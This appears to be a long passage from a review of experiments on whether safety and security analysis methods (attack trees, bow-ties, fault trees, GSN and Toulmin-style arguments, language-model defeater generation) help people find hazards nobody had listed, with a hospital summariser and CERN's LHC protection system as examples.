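Earlier research on listing gave mixed results. Decisions and Designs' *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977), a review of work for the American defence department, describes a study by Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff in which people estimated the sizes of categories. Listing every example they could remember improved their estimates in one task but made no difference in another. The review warns that listing may raise people's confidence without improving their judgement when they use it on the wrong kind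 of problem. It also mentions a study of causes of death in which explaining the availability bias to participants did not improve their estimates.

### Drawing attack trees to find threats

Most experiments in which people draw the tree come from computer security, and they mainly compare attack trees with misuse cases. A misuse case diagram starts from the normal use of a system, showing the people involved and what they do. The analyst then adds attackers, what they might do, and the security measures that would stop them. For the ward's summariser, the diagram could show a doctor requesting a summary, with a hostile letter-writer beside the step where the software reads the post. An attack tree of the same system would start from a single goal, such as obtaining another patient's record.

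Opdahl and Sindre compared the two techniques with students in 2009. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) reports, in its review of earlier research, that attack trees were more effective. The students nevertheless had similar opinions of both techniques. Their opinions therefore said little about which technique had worked better, which is a reason for caution about studies that measure only whether people like a method.

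Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, ran the comparison with practitioners at their workplaces, who also tended to identify more threats with attack trees. However, the threats they found with misuse cases tended to be associated with earlier stages of development, a pattern the student experiments had not shown. Karpati and colleagues recommend using both techniques.

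The diagrams may differ in this way because the analyst building an attack tree must work out, at every node, how an attacker could achieve that step. This suits a search for many detailed methods. A misuse case shows what people want the system to do, so it may draw attention to the requirements. On the ward, someone looking at normal use might ask why the model needs access to every patient's record, while someone building a tree might list five ways to steal a password. The tree would give the higher count, but the question about access could lead to a bigger change in the design.

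In these experiments, people produced more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases, but the results don't show whether attack trees are better than no diagram at all. Misuse cases require the analyst to draw people and normal activities as well as attacks, which may have used up time or attention. An experimenter would need a third group that simply listed threats to tell how much of the difference came from attack trees helping and how much from misuse cases getting in the way.

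### Bow-ties, and people who know the system

A bow-tie diagram shows an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left in a structure resembling a fault tree, and its possible consequences on the right. Analysts draw barriers on both sides. If the event is a doctor relying on a summary that omits an allergy, a barrier on the left might be a rule that the doctor must open the full notes. A barrier on the right might be a nurse who checks the patient's allergy wristband before giving the drug.

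In *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security*, Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues (2019) had security experts and graduate students in security use the technique to analyse a digital exam. In this kind of exam, many students sit in one room and answer on their own laptops over a wireless network, without books or notes. The graduate students had little experience of security modelling, but as a group they covered most of the threats and consequences that the experts identified, and added others.

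The additions are interesting, but they are weak evidence for bow-ties because every participant used the technique on this case, and the misuse case experiment that Meland and colleagues used for comparison concerned a different system. The students also knew a good deal about exams, and probably about how people cheat in them, just as the pharmacists and night staff on the ward know things about the summariser that the project team has never written down. The students might have produced many of the same threats in a meeting without a diagram.

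The result also applies only to the students as a group. Twenty people who each think of one unusual threat will together produce a long list, even if each misses most of what an expert finds, so a company that replaced its expert with a single student could not expect the same coverage. Meland and colleagues also limit the finding to a well-defined task and a familiar system.

The groups differed more in what they proposed to do. Students concentrated on barriers that prevent an attack, while experts gave more attention to what should happen after one succeeds. So even when a student and an expert find the same threat, the resulting changes to the system may differ.

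### Fault trees against other hazard analyses

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) compared fault trees with FMEA, which lists the ways each part could fail, and STPA, which examines unsafe control actions. In the experiment, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart learned all three techniques. The study measured effectiveness by the software safety requirements that the students identified. STPA was the most effective and fault trees the least, but STPA also took the longest.

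This gives some outside support to the claims of STPA's developers, though only from a small group of students. STPA also took longer, and students who had spent the same extra time on a fault tree might have found more requirements too, so a project manager with a fixed number of hours can't tell from the ranking which method to choose. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner planned a further evaluation with safety experts in industry.

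Several requirements can also concern the same hazard. On the ward, "the software must read scanned letters" and "the software must warn the doctor when it cannot read a letter" both concern an omitted allergy, which was already in the log. A method could therefore produce many more requirements than its rival without adding any hazards to the log. The extra requirements would still be useful to programmers, who build from them.

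The low ranking of fault trees is unsurprising, because someone has to supply the top event before the analyst can look for its causes. STPA requires analysts to go through every command in the system and consider several ways each could be unsafe. This procedure resembles a set of prompts, which the people reading the car trees seem to have lacked.

### Whether people can read the diagrams

Recent experiments have focused on attack-defense trees, which add the defender's countermeasures to an attack tree. Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2024) tested 25 people in *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* and found that they understood the notation well, thought it useful and intended to use it. Schiele and Gadyatskaya compared 53 computer science students with 49 students from other fields to see whether people need a technical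 background to do as well. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they used or viewed the trees.

Schiele and Gadyatskaya also had each participant choose a scenario and draw a tree for it. The trees were similar in size, depth and quality regardless of the participants' backgrounds, which is encouraging for a team that wants nurses or managers to take part. But because participants chose their own scenarios, there was no common list of attacks to check the trees against for omissions.

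Gerritse (2026), in *From Attack Trees to Attack Graphs*, could check for omissions because the diagram contained the answers. Her 36 participants saw the same attacks both as an attack-defense tree and as an attack graph, which shows a system's states and the actions that lead from one to the next. They more often found the tree clearer for identifying the attacker's main goal and the place where a countermeasure acts. In the most complex scenario, however, they listed a more complete set of attack paths with the graph. Many still preferred trees overall.

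So people can overlook an attack that the tree contains. Readers of a tree have to work out complete routes from its AND and OR branches, whereas a graph shows the routes step by step. People preferred trees despite this, which is another reason not to judge a diagram by how much people like it. An earlier comparison by Lallie and colleagues, summarised by Schiele and Gadyatskaya, also found attack graphs more effective than fault trees. In that study, computer scientists did much better than other participants with both diagrams, contrary to what Schiele and Gadyatskaya later found for attack-defense trees.

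These studies can help someone choose a notation for a mixed team. They provide little evidence about whether people find missing hazards, because a participant can understand every symbol in a tree without realizing that a branch is missing.

### How building can help when reading does not

The results for builders and readers are compatible if branch labels work as reminders. Under the availability explanation, the label "ignition" helps a person recall ignition faults, but "all other problems" doesn't bring any specific fault to mind. A person building a tree keeps writing new labels, each of which can remind them of more causes, while a reader has only the labels already in the tree.

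An analyst building an attack tree for the ward might write "attacker logs in with a stolen staff password", wonder who has passwords, remember the agency nurses, and add a branch for accounts left open after a nurse leaves. The same analyst may never think of the nurses when reading a finished tree that lacks that branch.

This account fits the experiments, but none of them tested it by giving the same people both tasks, or tested what happens when builders look back at their own finished trees. The label may have helped builders while they were working, but once they stop, they too have a diagram that doesn't show the missing branches. Their effort could also make them more confident, as it did for the people who struggled to produce a long list of reasons. A sensible precaution is to have someone else build a second tree without seeing the first, and then compare the two.

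The building experiments also don't show how much the extra threats matter, because they count a fifth way of stealing a password the same as a design that exposes every patient's record. Experimental tasks are also far shorter than the months that a real attack tree can take, so they cannot show whether more time would help people find subtler attacks or produce more variations on the ones they already have.

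None of these results meets the tests set out earlier for a hazard that was new to the engineers. The students analysed cases that the experimenters had chosen. The practitioners in the study by Karpati and colleagues were also doing experimental tasks, and a longer list of threats in such a task does not show that anyone learned something new about a working system or changed it.

A higher count also doesn't measure how many threats both groups missed. Analysts using attack trees might find twice as many threats as those using misuse cases and still miss most of those that exist. Studies have examined missed threats for STRIDE, a method that prompts analysts with six types of security threat, and LINDDUN, a similar method for privacy. Schiele and Gadyatskaya report that in the studies by Scandariato and colleagues on STRIDE and by Wuyts and colleagues on LINDDUN, most of what participants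 identified was correct, but they missed many threats.

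## Experiments on people and language models reviewing safety arguments

After engineers write a safety argument, someone else usually reviews it and may notice what they missed. Supporters of GSN and CAE expect diagrams to help because the reviewer can trace each claim to its evidence. Few experiments have tested this on people. Most recent work has instead focused on language model reviewers, which read a claim and list reasons to doubt it.

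### Rebuilding an argument in Toulmin's format

The closest experiment with people comes from MITRE, an American research organisation, and used short articles instead of safety cases. Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues (2004), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, recruited 22 employees of a research corporation who belonged to its intelligence analysis network. Twelve read an article arguing that better health care in the United States could also be cheaper, and the other ten read one arguing that the Saudi monarchy would not survive the next ten years. The experimenters had edited both articles to look reasonable but contain serious holes, and neither article addressed any objection to its claim.

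Participants rated how sound the argument was on a five-point scale and completed a short tutorial. They then filled in a template that gave the article's claim and left blanks for the evidence, the warrant, the backing for the warrant, a qualifier such as "presumably", and any rebuttal. This took 44 minutes on average, about twice as long as reading the article. Then they rated the argument again.

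After filling in the template, readers of the health article rated it 0.6 points less sound on average, while ratings of the Saudi article did not change significantly. Cheikes and colleagues had written the Saudi article so that its evidence and warrant were easy to pick out, but readers of the health article had to work out the structure themselves. The researchers suggest that the format may help people evaluate badly organised arguments. If so, the benefit may come from reconstructing the argument, which a reviewer who receives a finished GSN diagram does not have to do.

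The experiment had no control group that only reread the article and thought about it for 44 minutes, so a second look may explain the lower rating. Participants also judged soundness and did not have to name what was missing. The rebuttal boxes come closest to testing whether people could do so. Nine of the ten people with the Saudi article wrote in at least one rebuttal, and one person wrote nine, although the article contained none. The empty boxes may have prompted them to think of objections. But the experimenters counted the entries without judging them, so some may not have been objections, and the entries did not lower the group's rating.

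The completed templates also varied widely. For the same Saudi article, one person listed a single piece of evidence and another listed 22.

In the second half of the experiment, participants saw somebody else's template for the article they had not read, and then read the article. They rated the health argument 1.2 points less sound from the template than from the article. Cheikes and colleagues doubt that this is because the template revealed weaknesses that were harder to see in the prose, since the people who found a template hardest to understand tended to give the lowest ratings relative to the article. A reviewer may mark an argument down because the diagram is confusing.

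### What a formal check can catch

Some researchers want software to do part of the review. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* surveyed 20 papers that proposed writing safety arguments, or similar ones, in a formal syntax or symbolic logic. Six claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion, but none offered substantial evidence.

Graydon relies on philosophy's old distinction between formal and informal fallacies. A formal fallacy is a mistake in the shape of an argument, so it can still be seen when the statements are replaced with meaningless symbols. Suppose someone on the ward's team argues that if a summary contains an invented dose, the software blocks it, and that since the software blocked this summary, it must have contained an invented dose. A proof checker would reject the inference, since the software might have blocked the summary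 for another reason. It would also catch premises that contradict each other.

An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean. Graydon gives a short program the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, and the program proves that the Desert Bank is next to a river. Every step is valid, but "bank" means something different in each premise. A person notices this at once, but the program cannot detect it.

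For a similar reason, the software checker cannot detect a missing hazard. It can confirm that each entry in the ward's log has a claim and that each claim has evidence, but it cannot compare the log with the ward to see whether any hazards were left out. An author can make the argument valid by adding the premise that all hazards have been identified, but Graydon points out that the uncertainty then moves to that premise.

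Errors in real safety arguments seem to be mostly informal. Graydon examines an earlier review by Greenwell and colleagues that found 45 fallacies in three safety arguments. In sixteen, the author gave the wrong reasons for a claim, and in five, the author left out key evidence. None was strictly formal. People are needed to find such errors, but they do not find them reliably. Two of Greenwell's reviewers each missed fallacies that the other flagged.

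Controlled comparisons of GSN or CAE with the same argument in plain text are hard to find. Graydon reports only that many authors favour the diagrams and others favour prose. Cheikes and colleagues searched the literature in 2003 for experiments on Toulmin's format and found one since 1990. It tested the format's value in training and showed no difference from a control group. The belief that diagrams help reviewers notice omissions therefore has little or no direct experimental support.

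### Asking a language model for defeaters

*Eliminative argumentation* depends on people thinking of doubts, and *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* proposed that language models could suggest some that engineers overlook. Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, then tried this with GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT. Their procedure was simple:

1. Take the claims out of an existing assurance case, along with the defeaters that human analysts had already recorded for them.
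2. Instruct the model to act as an expert safety analyst and find all the unique defeaters for whatever claim it receives.
3. Send one claim at a time, each independently of the others, with no description of the system and no example of a good answer.
4. Have two researchers separately compare the model's answers with the analysts' defeaters, and mark each of the latter as a complete match, a partial match or no match.

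The researchers used two cases. The first, which supplied 61 claims and 103 defeaters, covers the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beams. The second was a fragment they had written themselves to argue that a small drone's battery holds enough charge for its mission. It had six claims and 20 defeaters.

In both cases the model completely matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters and partially matched more than a third. It missed 17 altogether, under 15% of the total. The two researchers agreed closely in their marking.

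Many of these matches are loose. An analyst had written "unless there are incorrect readings", and the model suggested that sensors might be badly calibrated, which is one cause of incorrect readings. The measure also gives the model credit for repeating what people had already found, so even a model with a perfect score would add nothing to the documents.

GPT-3.5's misses are more informative. It had trouble with defeaters that challenged an unstated assumption. For example, one claim about the collider concerned the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might be mistaken for it. The model did not question the choice of signal and looked for other problems. Unlisted hazards often depend on an assumption of this sort. However, GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its failures are a poor guide to current models.

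Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 14 works on the subject for NASA and objected to this whole type of test. One reason they give is that the published cases may have been in a model's training data, so the model may be reproducing them. This is a fair concern about cases taken from academic papers, but less of a problem for the drone battery case, which Gohar and Lutz had only recently written. The model did about as well on that case as on the others.

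### Five defeaters that nobody had listed

Gohar and Lutz also asked the model for more defeaters of the battery claims, beyond those on their list, and concluded that it can find "unforeseen" ones. They name five:

- a failed component drains the battery;
- an emergency elsewhere forces the drone to stay up longer;
- the drone misses a waypoint and the pilot has to go back to it;
- the drone uses extra power trying to recover a lost GPS signal;
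- the drone has to keep dodging something, such as attacking birds.

None of the five defeaters was in the documents, but it is much less clear whether they were new to the engineers. The researchers, who knew the domain and had written the case, judged the defeaters themselves. They asked whether each one could reasonably have been on the list, but did not record whether anyone on the team already knew of it. Someone certainly knew about bird attacks, since the researchers write that birds attack drones quite often.

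The five are also new causes of one familiar problem, a battery that runs out before the mission ends. They resemble the scanned letters on the ward, from which the team learned of another way an allergy could be omitted. A drone designer could use the five causes to set a larger power reserve, but Gohar and Lutz do not report that the drone was changed.

They also don't count the useless suggestions, though they mention that the model produced redundant and far-fetched defeaters, including some about budget constraints. Without a total, a reader can't tell whether finding the five good suggestions meant reading ten or two hundred.

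Graydon and Lehman point out that many published defeaters, such as a power failure, are failures that an ordinary safety analysis already covers. They ask whether searching for defeaters adds to that analysis or repeats it, and at what cost. Gohar and Lutz did not run a hazard analysis of the drone first, so an FMEA might have quickly found the same five defeaters.

### What developers and practitioners accepted

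Other studies used GPT-4 models. In January 2024, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* reported "excellent proficiency" based on a quiz about the notation. Two researchers graded the model's answers to 22 questions, such as what types of defeater exist, from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. Some questions asked for a sample claim with a defeater, but none asked the model to find a defect in a real case. Graydon and Lehman observe that the answers to such quizzes are in manuals that anyone can read online.

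The same group, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, then tested GPT-4 Turbo on real material in *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*. They used nine fragments from two published cases, one nuclear and one from aviation, and ran the model with and without information about the system, and with and without an example. They call the results "relatively moderate", which is much weaker than the quiz results had suggested, so knowing the rules of a notation is evidently a different skill from finding what is wrong with an argument.

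A stronger test is to ask the people who built the case to judge the defeaters. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) generated 171 defeaters for the collider's protection system and for a car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The developers of each case confirmed 25% of them, about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument, so a reviewer would have to read about four defeaters for each one the developers accepted.

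Viger (2025), in slides also titled *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, reports that about 5% of the defeaters were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair, while about 52% gave concrete details of what was wrong, where in the argument, and why. Many of the unconfirmed defeaters must therefore have been readable, and some quite specific, but they did not persuade the developers.

Viger also reports a study in which eight practitioners used the model while working on assurance cases. They added about 32% of the model's defeaters to their cases and found the model especially useful as a check after their own first pass. About 23% of the defeaters came only from the practitioners and about 30% only from the model. The model-only defeaters are the best evidence so far that a model can supplement a human reviewer, because people who were actively looking for defeaters had not written them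 down. However, the study was small and conducted by the tool's developers, and the figures do not show how many of the additions to the cases concerned an unknown hazard or led anyone to change a system.

Viger argues that the model's mistakes are fairly harmless, because an invented defeater creates false doubt instead of false confidence. This holds for a single defeater, but engineers who have answered 171 objections over a whole case may feel that they have considered everything, much as people who struggled to list reasons for a failure concluded that few others remained. Graydon and Lehman add that supervising a model's output differs from thinking up defeaters, and that nobody knows how well people do it. They also fear that automation will tempt engineers to take shortcuts.

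### How well reviewers agree about a good defeater

All these percentages depend on human judgement. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured how closely two reviewers had agreed when scoring the GPT-4 defeaters that Viger and colleagues generated. The reviewers gave each defeater three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how specifically it identified the flaw, its place in the argument and the reason it mattered. One defeater for the collider was that the argument relied entirely on a single system to detect dangerous beam loss. It scored 2 for the flaw and 2 for the place, but 1 for the reason, which was vague.

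Rohlinger and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. When marking the reasons given for the cruise control defeaters, the two reviewers agreed 42 times out of 75, or 56%. Because both gave mostly high marks, they would have agreed about 57% of the time by chance, so kappa was slightly below zero. The highest kappa for any component in either case was 0.44. With this much disagreement about whether a defeater is clearly reasoned, a success rate based on such marks could change considerably with different reviewers.

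Rohlinger and colleagues trained classifiers to do the marking instead and report an average score of 0.84 out of 1. The score is less impressive than it looks because they tested the classifiers mainly on defeaters the reviewers had disagreed on, and the classifiers gave nearly everything the top mark, including 40 of the 42 reasons for cruise control. When one reviewer gives a 1 and the other a 2, a program that always gives a 2 will match one of them. The classifiers' agreement with each reviewer separately remained low.

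They also propose automatically measuring a defeater's novelty by how much its text differs from that of other defeaters. This could filter out repetition, but it can't show that a hazard was new to the engineers, who may have already known it under another name.

Some work with newer models has moved on to other tasks. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) studies the review of entire GSN cases, which it describes as previously unexplored. The 2026 study of defeater quality still uses GPT-4's output from 2024. Current models might well find more than GPT-4 did, but researchers would still need to ask engineers what they already knew.

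### A checklist of defeaters

Graydon and Lehman suggest that engineers might do as well with a checklist if a model mostly reproduces common types of objection. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) provide material for such a checklist in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. They searched 20 years of literature but found only six safety arguments with usable defeaters, in ten papers, including their own work on drones. They sorted the defeaters into seven groups: logical fallacies, operating context, evidence, requirements, system structure, deliberate attack and uncertainty.

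Some entries could lead a reviewer to problems that the existing argument leaves out. In the ward example, a reviewer who reached "missing requirements" might ask whether the summariser is required to check that a drug is still current, and so find the stopped blood thinner. The entry for unknown risks is less helpful. In its example, "an unforeseen phenomenon" makes a drone misidentify obstacles, but the phenomenon isn't named. This is no more useful as a reminder than the "all other problems" branch on the car's fault tree.

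Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed categories in their taxonomy may limit people's creativity and reinforce familiar patterns. They tried the taxonomy on a drone flight authorisation system but have left user studies for later. Nobody has compared reviewers who use it with reviewers who use a language model or neither.

### Whether the notation did any work

In the *CoDefeater* experiment, the model received single sentences in English, without a diagram or the surrounding argument, and still matched most of the analysts' defeaters at least partly. Gohar and Lutz say they did not set out to test a notation. Someone had to break the case into claims, which may have helped by giving the model narrow questions, but a numbered list of claims would have worked as well as a diagram.

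The drawback of narrow questions is that they exclude hazards unrelated to the claim being reviewed. If the ward's team submits the claim that the risk from omitted allergies is acceptably low, a good answer might mention scanned letters or hurried doctors, but it should not mention a stopped blood thinner. To find the blood thinner problem this way, the team would have to submit the assumption that the log contains all credible hazards, together with the log and some account of the ward. Alternatively, it could skip the argument, describe the summariser in a paragraph and ask what might hurt a patient. Gohar and Lutz cite work by Diemert and Weber that found ChatGPT effective in hazard analysis, which starts from the system and needs no safety argument.

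Shahandashti and colleagues made a partial comparison by varying how much information about the system they gave the model, but they used eliminative argumentation throughout. For a direct test, experimenters could choose a system with a hazard that its engineers discovered late and remove every mention of that hazard from the safety case. One group of reviewers, human or machine, would get the diagram, another the same argument in prose, and a third only a description of the system, all with equal time or the same number of queries. The experimenters would then count how many reviewers in each group named the missing hazard and how many false alarms each group raised.

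## A safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider, checked by CERN's engineers

Most of the experiments so far have not included people who ran the system and could say which hazards they already knew about. A study at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, comes closer to doing so. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) used public documents to build a large safety argument for part of the Large Hadron Collider. Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the argument and a list of its defeaters, or reasons it might be wrong.

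The collider sends two beams of particles in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring at nearly the speed of light. A single beam has the energy of an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, and could badly damage the machine if it strayed. The machine protection system watches for trouble and "dumps" the beams, which means steering them out of the ring into large graphite blocks. It has four main parts:

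- The beam loss monitors, about 4,000 of them, detect stray particles and report them within 80 microseconds.
- The interlock system collects permission signals from all over the machine and tells the dump system when permission has gone. This takes up to 120 microseconds.
- The dump system steers the beams out, which takes up to 178 microseconds.
- The safe machine parameters system sends the other parts values they need, such as the beam's current energy, from which the monitors set their alarm thresholds.

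The three worst cases add up to 378 microseconds, just inside the limit of 400.

The argument's top claim is that the system protects the collider against damage from beam losses. Viger and colleagues left out the system's other main task, protecting the superconducting magnets. The argument therefore does not cover the kind of accident that had already closed the collider for more than a year, an uncontrolled release of energy from the magnet circuits in 2008. As with a fault tree, the choice of top claim determined which hazard the analysts would study. Most of the doubts listed under that claim are ways the protection could fail, so a new doubt is usually a new failure mode for a hazard that was already known.

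### From a claim to its evidence

Three of the four people who built the argument worked for Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian consultancy that specialises in such arguments, and the fourth was a doctoral student. They spent two weeks reading papers, technical reports and a dissertation, and about seven weeks writing, with each person responsible for one part of the system. Five other engineers then reviewed the argument, which has 506 nodes, including 146 claims, 70 pieces of evidence, 105 defeaters and one assumption.

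One branch concerns the interlock system, and in simplified form it runs like this:

```
Claim: the interlock reports a loss of permission within 100 microseconds
└─ Strategy: consider the foreseeable ways this could fail
   └─ Defeater: unless damage to the permit loop interferes with the report
      └─ Answer: there are redundant loops, and the design fails safe
         └─ Evidence: if a line is damaged, the 10 MHz signal stops,
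            which leads to a dump request
```

The permit loop carries a 10 MHz signal for as long as the beams may circulate. It works like a handle that a train driver must hold down to keep the train moving. A broken cable stops the signal, which triggers the dump system. The damage could interrupt an experiment but shouldn't stop the beams from leaving the ring. This is based on a CERN document on the interlock's architecture.

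The doubt is sensible, but CERN's designers had dealt with it long before anyone drew the diagram. It is also one of four defeaters that came from asking how the transmission could fail, and engineers doing an FMEA ask that about every component. The notation provided a place to record the doubt and required an answer to it, but an engineer filling in an ordinary FMEA table would probably have written it down too.

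The exercise took 91.9 working days, not counting the time of CERN's experts. Viger and colleagues call this negligible compared with the ten years it took to build the collider and the roughly 200 million dollars the protection system cost. A manager would learn more from a comparison with what 92 days of testing or another hazard analysis would have found.

### What the experts made of 105 doubts

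Before the review, the team sorted its defeaters into six categories, mainly by how well the public documents dealt with them. It then moved 27 of them to other categories in response to the CERN experts' comments.

| Category | Meaning | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | Nothing mitigates the risk | 9 | 7 |
| Not explored | The documents do not explore the scenario | 6 | 3 |
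| Some understanding | The documents address the risk without spelling it out | 24 | 14 |
| Understood | The documents describe the doubt, but the mitigation is not simple or obvious | 50 | 57 |
| Well understood | The documents describe both the doubt and the mitigation precisely | 13 | 23 |
| Not relevant | The doubt is no significant risk to the system | 3 | 1 |

After the review, 94 defeaters (14 + 57 + 23) counted as understood to some degree. Viger and colleagues print 95, apparently an addition error. One defeater was irrelevant. The remaining ten are the study's main result, and comprise seven residual risks and three unexplored scenarios. CERN's experts confirmed that all ten were relevant, and the documents the team had used did not detail them.

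All 27 moves were into "understood" or "well understood". Fifteen defeaters initially looked like gaps to the team, but five of them were resolved when CERN's experts explained what protected the machine. For two of those five, the answer was in public material that the team had not collected.

Three scenarios stayed unexplored. The experts confirmed that these doubts were relevant and that the team's documents contained no mitigation for them, but the collider may still have mitigations that the documents don't mention.

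### Whether CERN learned of a hazard

People from the same project have described the result in two quite different ways. In *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, an earlier paper on the same argument, Millet, Diemert and colleagues write that ten defeaters "expose unmitigated risks" in the protection system. But in *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument*, a set of slides from Critical Systems Labs, Joyce, Millet and colleagues (2023) concede that the method "didn't reveal any previously unknown vulnerabilities" and say it instead found gaps in the public documentation.

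Both statements could be true if CERN already knew of the ten risks and had decided to accept them. But "unmitigated" is probably too strong, because the team left some defeaters as residual when it could not find public supporting evidence. The admission in the slides is more credible, since a firm that sells this kind of work had good reason to report any discovery. So there is no sign that CERN's engineers were unaware of any of the ten doubts, even though the documents had not recorded them.

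There is also no sign that the collider changed. The experts made 20 comments, and the changes Viger and colleagues list are all to the argument, such as corrected claims and extra evidence. The team also used the argument to propose measurements that CERN could track, such as how often the interlock responds too slowly. Rees, Casey and colleagues count 19 of these in *A discussion on the use of Eliminative Argumentation (EA)* (2023) and report that CERN's existing system for analysing operating data largely covered them. They add that discussing the measurements helped identify "potentially unrealized loss events", but they don't name any.

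In June 2023, a CERN working group discussed using the measurements to extend the monitoring of the protection system (Felsberger, Mikulec and Uythoven, 2023, *RAWG meeting 06.06.2023*). One participant suggested checking whether CERN's existing indicators matched what was identified as critical in the argument. Any mismatch would show that either the monitoring or the argument needed work. The meeting's minutes mention no new hazard or design change.

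Finding anything new in the protection system was hard, because its designers had worked on it for about ten years and it had been running for well over a decade by the time of the study. Most of its unexpected problems had probably already occurred. Viger and colleagues point out that engineers normally write such an argument while they are developing a system, when it can still influence the design. Their result is therefore weak evidence about what the method would find in a new product like the ward's summariser. They think a late argument is mainly useful for preserving knowledge as staff retire, which is a real benefit but comes from documenting what engineers already know.

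The people involved were also close to the system and to each other. Critical Systems Labs had audited parts of the protection system between 2009 and 2012, and Viger and colleagues say the knowledge from those audits helped them. Millet and colleagues say that the four people who wrote the argument had no prior knowledge of the system, but that some of the paper's authors had taken part in the earlier reviews. Millet and colleagues also thank three CERN staff for reviewing the argument, and all three are co-authors of the 2025 study. Their answers may still be right, but a stricter test would use experts with no stake in the paper.

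### Precision, recall and the doubts nobody wrote down

Viger and colleagues measured their success in two ways. Precision is the share of the doubts the team called relevant that CERN agreed were relevant. Recall is the share of all known relevant doubts that the team had identified:

precision = 102 / 102 = 1

recall = 102 / (102 + 6) = 0.94

The perfect precision is less impressive than it looks, because the team took its information from documents about the system, many written by CERN's own people. CERN was therefore unlikely to dismiss many of the doubts. By contrast, Viger, Murphy and colleagues found that developers confirmed only a quarter of the defeaters that a language model generated. An analyst who stays close to the documents will rarely raise a foolish doubt or a surprising one.

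Recall is harder to interpret, because five of the six doubts that count as missed were already in the argument. Two were labelled "not relevant", and three were claims that the experts turned into defeaters. The three senior experts reviewed an argument of 506 nodes and added only one entirely new doubt.

The figure of 0.94 could come from a nearly complete argument or from one with gaps that nobody noticed. People who looked at a pruned fault tree for a car failed to allow for its missing branches, and CERN's experts were also looking at a finished diagram. If there were 200 relevant doubts, recall would be 102/200, or 0.51.

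The one new defeater was that the loss monitors might process the beam's energy incorrectly. Critical Systems Labs had warned of something similar twelve years earlier in its audit of the monitors, *Review of the CERN LHC Beam Loss Monitoring System* (2011). It wrote that a wrong energy value from another system could set the alarm thresholds too high, so that the monitors might not request a dump during a dangerous loss. That warning was about a wrong value arriving from outside, while the new defeater was about the monitors' own processing, but someone who reread the audit might well have thought of the new defeater too.

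Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, who include two of the method's inventors, concede in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (2023) that listing doubts only shifts the question to "Have all doubts been identified?" Like Hawkins, they would answer by arguing that experienced people followed a systematic procedure, and they would tell the people responsible for the system that some doubt remains.

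A rough estimate of what remains is possible if two teams work separately. Suppose the hospital asks two teams to list the hazards of its summariser. The first lists 20 and the second lists 15, with 12 hazards on both lists. The second team has therefore found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it is equally good at finding the hazards that the first team missed, its 15 hazards are 60% of the total, which must be 25:

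estimated total = (20 × 15) / 12 = 25

Between them the teams have listed 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 hazards, so about two are still missing.

The calculation assumes that one team's chance of finding a hazard does not depend on whether the other team found it. But people with the same training and documents tend to miss the same hazards, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose both teams visited the ward only during the day, and ten more hazards arise only at night. The lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 25, but the true total is 35. The hazards that both teams miss in this way are the ones that most need finding. If the teams instead divide the work, with one taking the software and the other the staff, their lists will overlap little and the estimate will be too high.

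Someone also has to decide when two entries describe the same hazard. If a stricter judge found only 10 matches, the estimated total would rise to 30, the combined list would grow to 25, and the estimated number still missing would go from two to five. Because the result depends so much on that judgment, the method is better for warning that hazards are missing than for counting them. Two careful lists that barely overlap are a strong sign that a third would contain something new.

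The three CERN experts could have written down their own doubts before they read the argument. The researchers could then have compared the two lists and seen which of the ten doubts the experts already had in mind.

### Links between the subsystems

Joyce and colleagues report that CERN's experts were particularly interested in the links between subsystems. Because a different person wrote each of the four main branches, the team met regularly to look for dependencies between branches. They found six and marked each with a cross-reference. All six were under defeaters, four directly and two a step further down.

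In one example, the argument claims that the dump system's absorbers will safely absorb a stray beam. Their heat capacity is enough for a beam of normal particle density, but the dump system does not control the density. Someone added a defeater about abnormal beams, which the team could not answer from the dump system's branch of the argument. The answer was in the branch on the loss monitors, which explains how CERN monitors the beam to keep its density regular. An engineer who knew only the absorbers might have considered only their heat capacity.

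This is the study's best evidence that recording doubts helps people think, because accidents often arise where one group relies on something that another group controls. But the figure of six out of six is less striking given how the team searched. It looked for links mainly by taking the defeaters in each branch and asking whether another subsystem dealt with them, so most links were bound to end up under defeaters. The meetings may have mattered as much as the notation. For each link, the other subsystem already did what was needed, so the team found dependencies that the argument had to show but no new danger to the collider.

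### An ordinary audit and other industrial reports

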